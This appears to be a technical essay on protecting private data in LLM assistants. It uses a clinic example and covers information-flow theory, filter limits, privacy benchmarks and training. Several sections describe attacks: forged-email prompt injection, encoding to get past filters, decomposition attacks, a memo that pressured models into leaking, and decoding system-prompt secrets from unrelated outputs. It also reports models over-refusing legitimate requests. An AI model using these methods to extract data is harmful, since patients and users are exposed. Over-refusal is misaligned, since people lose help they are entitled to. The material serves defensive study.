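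A "where" policy limits releases to particular parts of the system. The clinic could require that patient details leave only through a booking component that fills in a fixed form, not in free text written by the model. A "when" policy limits the timing of releases. For example, a company may release a software key only after the customer has paid. Rule 5 depends mainly on "when", because the patient must have authorised the disclosure beforehand. Rule 1 specifies in detail what the assistant may send, but does not specify who may start a booking.

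### Releases that an attacker can't control

An attacker could exploit that gap by sending a forged request for an appointment. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced the property of that name, which requires that attackers have no influence over whether a system releases information or which information it releases. Myers and colleagues illustrate it with a program that publishes a secret z if a variable x is true. An attacker who can set x controls whether the program publishes the secret, and one who can overwrite z with another secret controls what it publishes.

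In an example from the University of Oregon, the attacker replaces the stored password with a different secret and then tests guesses against it. The password checker still reveals only whether a guess is right, as its policy allows, but its answers now give the attacker information about the other secret.

In Myers and colleagues' formal version, c[a] is the trusted program c together with whatever an attacker a adds to it. Leaving aside runs that never finish, the program is robust if, for any two attacks a and a′ and any two memories,

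$$\mathrm{out}_L(c[a],M_1)=\mathrm{out}_L(c[a],M_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{out}_L(c[a'],M_1)=\mathrm{out}_L(c[a'],M_2)$$

If an attacker can't tell two secrets apart by watching, they must not be able to tell them apart by interfering either. The forged laboratory email breaks this condition. An outsider who only watches can't distinguish one set of test results from another, but the email gets the assistant to forward the results.

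The condition is too strict for a clinic that takes bookings by email, because a patient's request for a scan is outside input that causes the assistant to send a date of birth to the imaging centre. Myers and colleagues relax the condition with endorsement, which lets the programmer mark a particular piece of untrusted input as trusted. The clinic could check the sender and then endorse only the fact that this patient wants an appointment. The rest of the email would then have no effect on what the assistant sends or where it sends it.

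Robustness also does not limit the release itself. A clinic that published all its records every night would satisfy it, as long as no attacker could influence the publication.

### How much gets out

Quantitative information flow measures how much information a system reveals. The simplest version, which Sabelfeld and Sands treat as an abstraction of "what", counts the groups of secrets an observer can tell apart.

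Take a four-digit PIN, chosen at random from 10,000 possibilities. An attacker's uncertainty is $\log_2 10{,}000\approx 13.3$ bits, and the chance of guessing it in one try is 0.01%. Now let the attacker ask questions first. If n different sequences of answers are possible, then

$$P_{\text{after}}\le n\cdot P_{\text{before}}$$

where P is the attacker's chance of a correct guess. The reason is that the attacker makes one best guess for each sequence of answers, so n sequences lead to at most n different guesses, and none of those PINs had more than a 0.01% chance to begin with.

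One yes-or-no answer has two possible outcomes, so it can at most double the chance of guessing the PIN, from 0.01% to 0.02%. Ten answers have 1,024 possible outcomes and can raise the chance to at most 10.24%. Fourteen answers are enough to find the PIN with certainty.

To reach these limits, the attacker has to ask questions that split the remaining possibilities in half, such as "Is it below 5,000?" Ten questions of the form "Is it 1234?" are much less useful. They have only eleven outcomes (a yes to one of the ten, or ten noes), so the chance of guessing the PIN rises to just 0.11%. One such question reveals about 0.0015 bits on average, but it reveals all 13.3 bits for the one customer in 10,000 whose PIN really is 1234. A declaration that limited only the average leak could still allow this.

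The calculation also assumes that the answer is strictly yes or no. If the assistant words its refusals in four different ways depending on the secret, there are more than two outcomes to count, even though a reader may take every refusal as the same no.

Several permitted answers can together reveal what the declaration forbids. Suppose the clinic won't reveal patients' ages, but lets the assistant confirm whether a patient is older than a given number, perhaps because some services have age limits. Mrs Lindqvist is 67, and someone who knows only that she is between 0 and 127 can work out her exact age by asking about enough different numbers.

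| Question | Answer | Ages still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Older than 63? | Yes | 64–127 |
| Older than 95? | No | 64–95 |
| Older than 79? | No | 64–79 |
| Older than 71? | No | 64–71 |
| Older than 67? | No | 64–67 |
| Older than 65? | Yes | 66–67 |
| Older than 66? | Yes | 67 |

Seven questions give her exact age. If the same person then asks every day whether she is older than 67, the first yes comes on her birthday, which gives away her full date of birth.

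A rule that lets the assistant answer "older than X?" for any X therefore lets it reveal the patient's age over repeated questions. The clinic could fix the threshold instead. If the assistant only confirms whether a patient is over 65, its answer places the patient in one of two age groups, and repeating the question on the same day reveals nothing new. Otherwise the clinic has to keep a running total of what has been revealed about each patient, covering every conversation and every recipient who might share answers with others. Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the answers, provides rules for keeping such a total.

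### What a filter can't establish

Many operators try to keep their promises by inspecting each message before it goes out. This works for a rule such as "no email contains the word dialysis", because each email either contains the word or doesn't. Such a rule is a trace property, meaning that each run of the system (a trace) can be judged on its own.

Noninterference is not a trace property, meaning it can't be checked from a single run. Suppose the assistant emails a patient "Please phone us to book". If all patients get this reply, it reveals nothing about any of them. If only patients in therapy get it and the others get a link to the booking page, it reveals that the patient is in therapy. The email is identical in both cases, so a filter that inspects only the email can't tell them apart. That requires knowing what the assistant would have written if the patient's record had been different.

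*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a wider class of requirements, called hyperproperties, which are conditions on a whole set of runs. Secure information flow is one of its main examples. If two runs differ only in the secret but produce different emails, the system violates noninterference. Matching emails don't prove that the system satisfies it, because an untested record may still change the output.

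A strict enough filter can force noninterference, for instance by replacing every outgoing message with the same acknowledgement. To let useful messages through, the clinic has to analyse how the system produces them. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for this, including checking a mathematical model of the system and monitoring the system as it runs. Myers and colleagues use a type system, a set of rules that a compiler applies to a program's text before it runs. They prove that any program that passes and contains no declassification satisfies noninterference. But their rules need a program in which every assignment and branch is written out. A language model's decisions come from arithmetic on its weights, with no written branch such as "if the patient is in therapy" for a compiler to check.

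### The case against filtering by meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that filters have a more basic problem. They consider a filter that passes a text if its meaning is permissible and otherwise replaces it with something like a refusal. They focus mainly on dangerous content such as malware, but their arguments also apply to private records.

Glukhov and colleagues' first argument is about outputs that contain programs. Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. No filter can therefore tell for every program whether it is harmful. Rice's theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real ones.

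The second argument covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation that a user describes, such as shifting each letter three places along the alphabet. It also assumes that a coded version of a forbidden text is forbidden if the recipient can decode it. Suppose the filter permits some texts and forbids others. A user can then choose a code that turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. When that permitted text appears, the filter can't distinguish an innocent use from a forbidden message in code. If it must block every text that might be a forbidden message in code, it has to block everything. The only filters that meet the requirement are therefore the one that permits every text and the one that permits none.

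The logic is sound, but the requirement is extremely demanding. Because two people could agree that "Tuesday" means dialysis, the filter would have to treat every email about a Tuesday appointment as a possible leak. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee but doesn't estimate how many leaks an ordinary filter would catch. When the assistant copies a medication list into an email by mistake, nobody has agreed on a code, and a filter may well stop it. Prompt injection fits the theorem better, since the attacker can supply the code in the injected text and then receive the output. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues noted that models often made mistakes in applying such codes, but that offers little protection when an agent can run a program to do the encoding.

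The theorem covers only filters that look at the output alone. Glukhov and colleagues say that it doesn't apply to a filter that also inspects the user's input, although recognising a disguised instruction can be just as hard. They didn't consider methods that examine the model's internal state. A system can also restrict its replies to a short list approved in advance, but this makes it considerably less useful. The argument also applies only if the model has the secret. If the clinic's software never fetched the therapy notes, the model can't reveal them from its context, even in code.

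### Harmless answers that combine

Even a filter that judged every message correctly would miss a secret spread over several messages. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. In one of their examples, a user asks in separate conversations for a company email with an attachment, a function that records keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a server. Each has ordinary uses, but together they make a program for stealing passwords.

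In the worst case, a user can extract a forbidden text using only two permitted replies. The user asks the model to convert the text into bits and to give one reply for 0 and the other for 1, starting a new conversation for each bit. A record of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 questions. The attack works only if the operator accepts such strange requests and doesn't notice thousands of them. For ordinary mosaics, the user also needs to know how the pieces fit together.

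Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic version in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They gave one language model a question that a larger model was not supposed to answer. The attacking model broke it into innocent-looking smaller questions, asked the larger model those, and used the replies to work out the answer. The test questions were multiple-choice, covered hazardous biology and chemistry, and had all been flagged as unsafe by a safety filter. The same filter checked every exchange during the attack.

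Glukhov and colleagues measured the attacker's belief in the correct answer before and after:

$$\text{leakage}=p_{\text{after}}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The logarithm alone would give the same result for a rise in the attacker's belief from 0.1 to 0.9 as for one from 0.001 to 0.009, though only the first leaves the attacker confident. Multiplying by the final belief makes the first rise count a hundred times as much as the second.

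With Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting the question produced an average leakage of 0.95 on the biology questions, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, an automated method that tries to trick the model into answering the forbidden question outright. The filter raised 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 1.15 for PAIR, and the attacks typically took six exchanges. On chemistry the leakage scores were 0.48 and 0.32, a gap that could be due to chance. With Llama-8B as the attacker, splitting the question was clearly better on both subjects. These results show that the attack works against a filter that checks messages one at a time. They don't indicate how fast a clinic would leak records, because they concern general knowledge and small attacking models.

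Limiting the leak from each answer doesn't always limit the total. Suppose one reply says that Mrs Lindqvist has the same treatment as patient 12, and another says that patient 12 is on dialysis. Neither reply alone reveals her treatment, but together they do. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε plus a term for this kind of dependence between answers. The extra term disappears under certain conditions, for example if every answer is a fixed function of the one secret the attacker is after.

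They also propose a defence that returns the model's real answer with some probability and an empty reply otherwise. Suppose the clinic will tolerate a total leak of one bit over ten questions, the extra term is zero, and the worst possible question reveals one bit. Each answer may then leak a tenth of a bit on average, so the assistant can answer only one question in ten, and honest users lose nine-tenths of the benefit.

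This guarantee assumes that an empty reply reveals nothing, that the operator can work out the worst possible question for every attacker it wants to cover, and that nobody gets more than k questions by opening a second account. The mechanism also gives every user the same ration, because it doesn't distinguish between them. A clinic that can identify its users doesn't have to ration the treating doctor's questions, and it can refuse a stranger altogether. It would need the ration only for people entitled to part of a record, such as an insurer with a long list of questions.

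## Teaching a model which disclosures are appropriate

A filter checks only the finished message, while the model that writes it also has the request, the record and the recipient's address in its context. An operator can therefore let the model decide what to reveal. The usual ways to improve its judgement are written instructions, worked examples and reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

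### Written instructions

The clinic could start by putting its five rules in the system prompt. Early tests showed that models needed such guidance. In ConfAIde, a 2024 benchmark based on contextual integrity, GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39% of the time. One of the benchmark's tasks is to write a meeting summary that leaves out a secret but includes everything the attendees need.

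PrivacyLens, from the same year, tests a model's actions instead of its answers to questions. The model receives a user's request and the results of earlier tool calls, then has to produce the final action, such as sending an email. In one case the user wants to write to a charity about a joint project, and a search of her notes also returns a page about a friend's troubled marriage. One language model checks whether the action reveals anything sensitive, and another rates its helpfulness from 0 to 3. The models first tested on these benchmarks are long out of date, but researchers still use PrivacyLens to compare methods.

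The way an instruction is written strongly affects how much a model leaks. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes PrivacyChecker, a prompt that makes the model list each possible transfer of information with its five contextual-integrity parameters. The model then decides whether to allow each transfer before it writes its response. On PrivacyLens, this cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33% to 8% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36% to 7%.

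Microsoft also compared PrivacyChecker's detailed instructions with a prompt that only asked for discretion, in tests where OpenAI's o3 model used working email and note-taking tools. With two tools, the leak rate was 24.3% with the simple prompt and 6.7% with PrivacyChecker. With three tools, the rates were 28.6% and 16.7%.

An operator can add a few worked examples to the prompt, or fine-tune the model on a larger collection of them. The model then learns to imitate the answers in these examples, so somebody has to write good ones. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the answers the model writes itself.

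### The developers' own rules

The developer trains its rules into a model before the clinic uses it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes privacy among the values Claude should weigh. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help an operator illegally violate users' privacy. Claude may decline to share its system prompt, but it should basically never lie.

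OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar document, which the company reorganised in October 2026. The 2025 editions barred models from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. What counted as private depended partly on context, so a model could give a public official's office number but not a personal one. The editions also required models to protect confidential material such as system messages.

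Rules this broad don't settle whether a billing clerk may see a diagnosis code. But the honesty rule does mean that when a man claiming to be Mrs Lindqvist's husband asks about her scan, the assistant shouldn't reply that the clinic has no such patient. It could instead tell everyone who asks that it can't confirm who is a patient.

### One training step

In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan, Inan and colleagues used only about 700 synthetic examples to train models to decide which disclosures are appropriate. Lan's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), describes the procedure in detail.

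GPT-4 wrote the 729 examples, 590 of them for training. Each contains a request and a list of facts about the people involved. GPT-4 also labelled each fact as required or restricted and picked a keyword for it, but the model being trained isn't given the labels. In one example, a student called Emily wants to email a tutoring centre. The required keywords are "Emily", "MATH201" and "integrals". The restricted ones are "123 Maple" (from her address), "uncle" (from a note about a relative's illness) and "C-" (her last exam grade).

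A training step starts with 32 such tasks. The model writes 16 answers to each, or 512 in total. Each answer has a reasoning part, where the model considers whether sharing each fact is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate, followed by the email itself. A program then searches the email for the keywords and calculates a reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the answer has the wrong format}\\[4pt] \dfrac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|}-\dfrac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

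A is the set of required keywords and D the set of restricted ones. An email with all three required keywords and no restricted ones scores 1. If it also mentions the C-, it scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. An email that reveals nothing scores 0, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

The software compares each answer with the other 15 for the same task:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

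Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer i, and $A_i$ is its advantage. Suppose four of Emily's 16 emails get a reward of 1, eight get 0.67 and four get 0.33. The mean is 0.67, so the best four have an advantage of about 1.4, the middle eight have zero, and the worst four have about −1.4. If all 16 had the same reward, the model would learn nothing from them.

Finally, the software adjusts the weights in four rounds of 128 answers each, making answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The method limits how much an answer's probability can usefully change in one step, and a small penalty discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour.

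Lan illustrates the effect of training with a request to tell relatives about a friend's new job. Before training, the model's email mentioned that the friend had left his old job because of the long hours. After 2,400 training steps, the email left out this detail, although the model's reasoning still described it as optional.

Keyword matching takes little compute and makes the reward easy to audit, but Lan acknowledges that it is coarse. If Emily's email mentioned "an illness in the family", it would lose no points. The reward also ignores what the model writes in its reasoning. Green, Gubri and colleagues found in *Leaky Thoughts* that this reasoning often contains sensitive user data, which can end up in the final answer or be extracted through a prompt injection.

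### Results of the training

Microsoft reports these results for four small open models on PrivacyLens. "Prompted" means the model had instructions to reason about contextual integrity but no extra training.

| Model | Leak rate: original | Prompted | Trained | Helpfulness: original | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
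| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

Training cut the leak rates of the Mistral and Qwen models by about a third without making them much less helpful. Prompting alone reduced Mistral's leaks slightly more but made the model far less helpful. Llama leaked little before training, mainly because it seldom did the task well. Among its helpful answers, the leak rate fell from 38.9% to 29.4% after training.

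The improvement on PrivacyLens is encouraging because its cases are longer than the training examples and involve detailed tool use. Training also helped Qwen2.5-7B on ConfAIde's meeting summaries, where the share of summaries that leaked the secret or left out something necessary fell from 85% to 45%. The failure rates after training are still high for a system that handles medical records.

The reward can be weighted towards either discretion or completeness. When Lan reduced the weight on restricted keywords to a quarter, Qwen2.5-7B leaked in 38.5% of PrivacyLens cases. When the weight on required keywords was reduced to a quarter instead, it leaked in 32.3% and its answers were slightly less helpful. Rewards can also be based on legislation, and *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses HIPAA and the EU's data protection and AI laws.

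### Long memories

ConfAIde and PrivacyLens mostly test whether a model can keep one or a few secrets in a single task. An assistant with a stored memory may have a hundred facts about someone, each suitable for some recipients and not for others. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested this situation with ten invented people. Each had about 147 recorded facts and 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or explaining symptoms to a hospital. A typical task called for sharing about seven facts and withholding 84.

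GPT-5 labelled the facts for each task while adopting three attitudes to privacy, from very protective to unconcerned. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed, so the remaining violations should be fairly clear. In one, a message to a landlord mentioned the tenant's suspended nursing licence, and in another, a message to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500.

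The violation rate is the share of a person's facts that a model improperly revealed at least once across five attempts at every task. It was 14.8% for GPT-4o, 25.1% for GPT-5, 38.5% for o3, 44.4% for both Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.3 70B, 46.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 56.9% for Mistral-7B and 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. These rates are much higher than the chance of a leak in any single message. GPT-5 had improperly revealed 0.1% of the facts after one attempt at one task, 9.6% after one attempt at each of 40 tasks, and 25.1% after five attempts at each.

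The models usually recognised which area of a person's life was relevant, but not which details. For example, GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but also 14.3% of those it should have withheld. Stricter prompts reduced violations, but also led the models to leave out more of the necessary facts. Reasoning before answering worked better for Qwen-3 30B, reducing violations with almost no loss of necessary information.

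The benchmark counts a fact as revealed only if the message states it in full, so it misses paraphrases. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) points out that many of the memories make sense only alongside others, and that much of the released data is unlabeled, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

### Pressure from a memo

Some disclosures happen because a document claims they are required. In *The Claws in Plain Sight*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and asked them to fill in a tool call for a neutral product offer. The tool had fields for all four values, but the study's policy prohibited sending any of them.

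The experiment used six levels of pressure, from empty fields to a memo in which a supposed compliance lead overrode all other instructions, and four levels of privacy policy. Each of five models ran one session per combination, for a total of 120 sessions.

In half the sessions, the model put at least one prohibited value in the tool call, and in those sessions it copied an average of 3.25 of the four values. When the prompt contained no privacy rule, the model leaked values in 20 of 30 sessions. This fell to 18 with a general rule to minimise data and to 14 with an explicit ban on the four values. The strictest policy also stated that it took precedence over memos and claims of authority, but the model still leaked values in 8 of 30 sessions.

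Under that policy, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaked nothing, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of its six sessions. Across all policies, Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, with 18 leaks in 24 sessions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, with five. But ten of Haiku's answers contained no usable tool call, so its low rate partly reflects failure to do the task. One task and so few sessions are too little to rank the models reliably. The study also recorded the calls without sending them, so a check before sending could still have stopped these leaks.

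The clinic couldn't rely on the models' explanations to catch such leaks either. Dong and colleagues searched for language about making an exception to a ban, and found none in the text accompanying the leaks in the 26 sessions where the DeepSeek models leaked.

### Persuasion in conversation

A person who wants information can also keep asking and offer new reasons. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated 756 conversations in which one model played a character with private information (a bank account number, home address or national identity number) and another played someone seeking it.

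The conversations covered four situations. Suppose the secret is a shopper's home address. In the first situation, another shopper asks for it while they compare laptops, when nobody needs it. In the second, a courier firm employee asks during the same discussion, although there is nothing to deliver. In the third, the shopper has made a purchase and the shop needs the address, but the person asking works in marketing. In the fourth, the delivery team asks after a purchase, and this is the only situation in which the shopper should share it.

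The table shows how many of 27 conversations ended with the character sharing the information. The variations on Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the character trusting or sceptical memories, or had it choose the action that best served its goals.

| Model and character | No need, no role | Relevant job elsewhere | Real need, wrong person | Rightful recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 2 | 16 | 27 |
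| Same, choosing by goals | 4 | 15 | 17 | 27 |
| Same, trusting | 14 | 24 | 17 | 27 |
| Same, sceptical | 0 | 3 | 12 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5 | 6 | 12 | 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 6 | 13 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 6 | 18 | 27 |

The characters did worst overall when the task required the information but the wrong person asked for it. The clinic would face this if the imaging centre needed Mrs Lindqvist's date of birth for a booking and a stranger wrote in asking for it.

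These models were playing people protecting their own data, which is different from an assistant handling a patient's data. Each situation had only nine scenarios, each run three times, and Gemini models wrote them all, so the differences between rows are more suggestive than precise. Developers have since released stronger models than any in these studies, and the newest may do considerably better.

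### The cost of refusing

A model can avoid leaks by sharing very little. In the simulated conversations, sceptical characters refused the rightful recipient in 5 of 27 cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the set-up as a social engineering attack and wouldn't play the characters at all, even when a university employee legitimately needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend. Ebead and colleagues counted these refusals separately because declining a role-play differs from refusing a real request.

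A model can also leave out necessary information without openly refusing. GPT-4o had the fewest violations in CIMemories, but it shared only 44% of the facts its tasks required, compared with 59% for Claude Sonnet 4. *CI-Work*, a benchmark of office agents, reports a similar trade-off. Agents that did more of the task often revealed more than they should have, and violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%.

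The two kinds of error can have very different consequences for the clinic. If the assistant leaves Mrs Lindqvist's insurance number out of an invoice, someone can send it the next day. If it refuses to give her medication list to the emergency doctor at two in the morning, she may be harmed before anyone notices. A leak rate doesn't measure either error, so the clinic should also test the assistant on requests it ought to grant.

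### Where to rely on the model's judgement

The best argument for trained discretion is that the clinic can't write a rule for every situation. For example, where rule 3 permits the answer "the dialysis unit", a model with good judgement could give the building and floor instead. If it doesn't know why someone wants the information, it could ask. *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts* (Yi, Suciu and colleagues, 2025) identifies ambiguity as a crucial barrier to good decisions about sharing, so asking would be useful.

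The argument against it is that the same model may decide differently when the wording changes, when someone applies pressure, or simply when it runs again. If an assistant improperly reveals a fact with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each email has a 1% chance of causing a leak, an attacker who can keep trying has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 emails, because one leak is enough.

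Later training can also undo a model's discretion. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it volunteer private details where they are irrelevant, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. The clinic fine-tuned its own model, so it can't assume that the developer's original test results still apply.

I would rely on the model's judgement for choices within a permitted disclosure, such as how to describe an appointment or how much detail a colleague needs. But under Rule 5, a single mistake could expose someone's therapy notes, so the clinic should keep those notes out of the model's context until a check outside the model has confirmed the patient's authorisation.

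## How secrets in a prompt show up in unrelated answers

Even if a model never mentions a secret it was told to keep, its answers can let somebody work it out. Keeping the therapy notes out of the context also prevents this kind of leak.

A secret in a prompt can affect unrelated answers because the probability of each new token depends on everything in the context. If a clinic changes one digit of a secret code in its system prompt, the token probabilities for an answer about parking change too, usually by very little. The reader sees only the tokens that the software picked, but a reader who knows how the model tends to answer with each possible secret in its context can check which secret fits the answer best.

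### Comparing candidate secrets

Suppose the clinic's system prompt contains a one-digit code and an instruction to keep it private. An outsider knows that the code is either 4 or 7 and asks the assistant for ten random digits. Suppose the assistant picks the protected digit only 1% of the time and each of the other nine digits 11% of the time. The assistant answers 7, 2, 9, 7, 5, 1, 8, 3, 0, 6.

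If the code is 4, each of these ten digits had an 11% chance. If the code is 7, eight of them had an 11% chance and the two 7s had a 1% chance. The outsider compares the two:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{answer}\mid 4)}{\Pr(\text{answer}\mid 7)}=\frac{0.11^{10}}{0.11^{8}\times 0.01^{2}}=\left(\frac{0.11}{0.01}\right)^{2}=121$$

If both codes were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the code is 4 is now 121/122, or about 99%. The two 7s provide all the evidence, because the other digits are equally likely under both codes. If the list had contained no 4s or 7s, the outsider would have learned nothing and could have asked for another list.

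Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, use this comparison on real models. They score each candidate secret s by the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, add up the scores over n answers, and choose the candidate with the highest total:

$$\ell(y;s)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid c(s),y_{<t}),\qquad \hat{s}=\arg\max_{s}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(y^{(i)};s)$$

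Here c(s) is the prompt with candidate s filled in, and y is an answer of T tokens. In the example above, the score is −2.21 for 4 and −2.69 for 7, so the guess is 4.

### PINs from lists of numbers

An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate these scores, so Bhardwaj and colleagues used open models that anyone can download. They put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, told the model not to reveal it, and asked it for ten random even numbers between 0 and 9999.

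A single list was often enough to tell a few possibilities apart. With four possible PINs and a fifth option of no PIN, the highest-scoring option was correct in 77% of 250 trials, compared with 20% for guessing. The model copied the PIN into about 2% of its lists, but copying doesn't explain the result, because accuracy stayed above 73% after the researchers discarded every list containing the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit.

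They then tried to identify each of 50 PINs from all 10,000 possibilities, using about 20 of these filtered lists per PIN. They recovered 24 PINs exactly, and the right PIN was among the top five candidates for 36. Each list reveals little, but the information accumulates across lists, as it does with repeated yes-or-no questions.

The method worked less well on other models, recovering one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B in smaller tests. An attacker also needs the right model to read the lists, because neither of these two could read Qwen's as well as Qwen could.

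### Codes from proprietary models

Fairoze and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need the weights. They tested eight proprietary models through their public interfaces and used only the text of the answers. The system prompt contained a random code of one, two, four or eight digits and an instruction never to reveal or hint at it. All eight models refused every direct request for the code.

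The researchers then made harmless requests, such as for a list of random numbers. For each model and code length, they generally used 1,000 codes and collected ten answers to each request. They trained a small language model, called a decoder, on answers for which they knew the code, and had it guess the codes behind other answers.

With one digit, the decoder was always right for six of the eight models. With two digits, it recovered every code from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had already seen other answers for each of those codes, but a real attacker could arrange that too, since there are only 100 two-digit codes. With four digits, it recovered 82% of codes exactly from Opus and 44% from Gemini. Reaching 82% for Opus required choosing each request based on the digits guessed so far. With fixed requests, the figure was 44%.

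Recovery from Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did not exceed chance at four digits or more. With eight digits, the decoder recovered at most 41% of individual digits on any model, compared with 10% by chance. First digits were easier to recover, and the decoder got them right more than 30% of the time on seven of the eight models, including Grok 4.1 Fast.

In this test, requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, while open-ended writing and short conversations leaked almost nothing. But a clinic's assistant could still leak a secret without handing out random numbers. In another test, Fairoze and colleagues used 178 requests from real users, hid a single digit in the prompt, and removed every digit from the answers before analysing them. A decoder using a numerical summary of the text's meaning still identified the secret digit in 61% of cases for Opus. Another decoder, using the length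 of the answers, identified it in 41% of cases for GPT-5.4.

They also tested whether the decoder could tell if a particular personal fact had been in Opus's context, using one invented person from the CIMemories benchmark. In one case, Opus wrote an email about someone's productivity at work, and the decoder correctly detected that the context had included a note about two books on adoption, which the email never mentioned. But the decoder was often wrong. It detected 64% of the facts that were present and raised a false alarm for about 32% of those that were absent. With the threshold set for only 2.4% false alarms, it detected 14% of the facts that were present, compared with 8% for a language model that looked for facts stated in the text.

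### Secret words in stories

An ordinary reader can also notice the leak. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained its secret word. But when the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about somebody finding an old stringed instrument and drawing a bow across it.

A second model then saw two stories and tried to pick the one written with a given secret word. Random guessing would be right half the time, but the model was right for 79% of Llama 4 Maverick's stories and 78% of Claude Opus 4.6's. In a harder test, it had up to 20 attempts to name the word from a single story, and it succeeded for 14 of 30 stories by Opus.

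Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leak, while the 70-billion-parameter model reached 84%. Short jokes leaked nothing, mainly because models tell the same few jokes whatever the secret is. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words.

### Suppression

Fairoze and colleagues propose that much of the leakage comes from suppression, which is a model's systematic avoidance of a value it has to protect. A person who picks random numbers but never says 7 gives something away about 7, and the toy calculation above works for the same reason. They put a number on it with a simple ratio:

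$$\text{suppression}=1-\frac{p}{q}$$

Of the numbers in the model's answers that are as long as the secret, p is the fraction that match it, and q is the fraction that would match by chance. The result is 0 for a model that treats the secret like any other number and 1 for a model that never outputs it. In the toy example it is 1 − 0.01/0.1, or 0.9.

The best evidence for this explanation is that only the protected value leaks. When Fairoze and colleagues put several numbers of the same length in the context, the decoder recovered the protected number far more often than chance from most of the models, but never did noticeably better than chance on the other numbers. Across the eight models, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. This correlation mostly reflects the gap between leaky and resistant models, and Opus suppressed less than GPT-5.4 but leaked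 more.

Holtzman and West told models to avoid any theme or image connected with the secret word, and in one case the avoidance was visible. Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse for secrets as unrelated as "copper" and "entropy", but wrote about a hospital waiting room when the secret was "lighthouse". Someone who had read the other stories could have guessed the word from the missing lighthouse.

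Suppression could also mean that a more forceful secrecy instruction makes a secret easier to recover. Fairoze and colleagues tested this with two-digit codes. The table shows how often the decoder got each digit right, with 10% expected by chance. The formal policy was a long list of forbidden ways to reveal the code, and the memory file listed a PIN among a user's personal details.

| Model | Formal policy | Standard instruction | One-line instruction | Memory file |
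|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |

Opus and GPT-5.4 leaked much more under the formal policy, while Gemini suppressed the code almost completely under every wording and always leaked. These figures are tentative because they come from only ten secret codes. The researchers also trained the decoder only on answers given under the standard instruction, so a low score may mean that the decoder had learned the wrong pattern rather than that the answers were safe.

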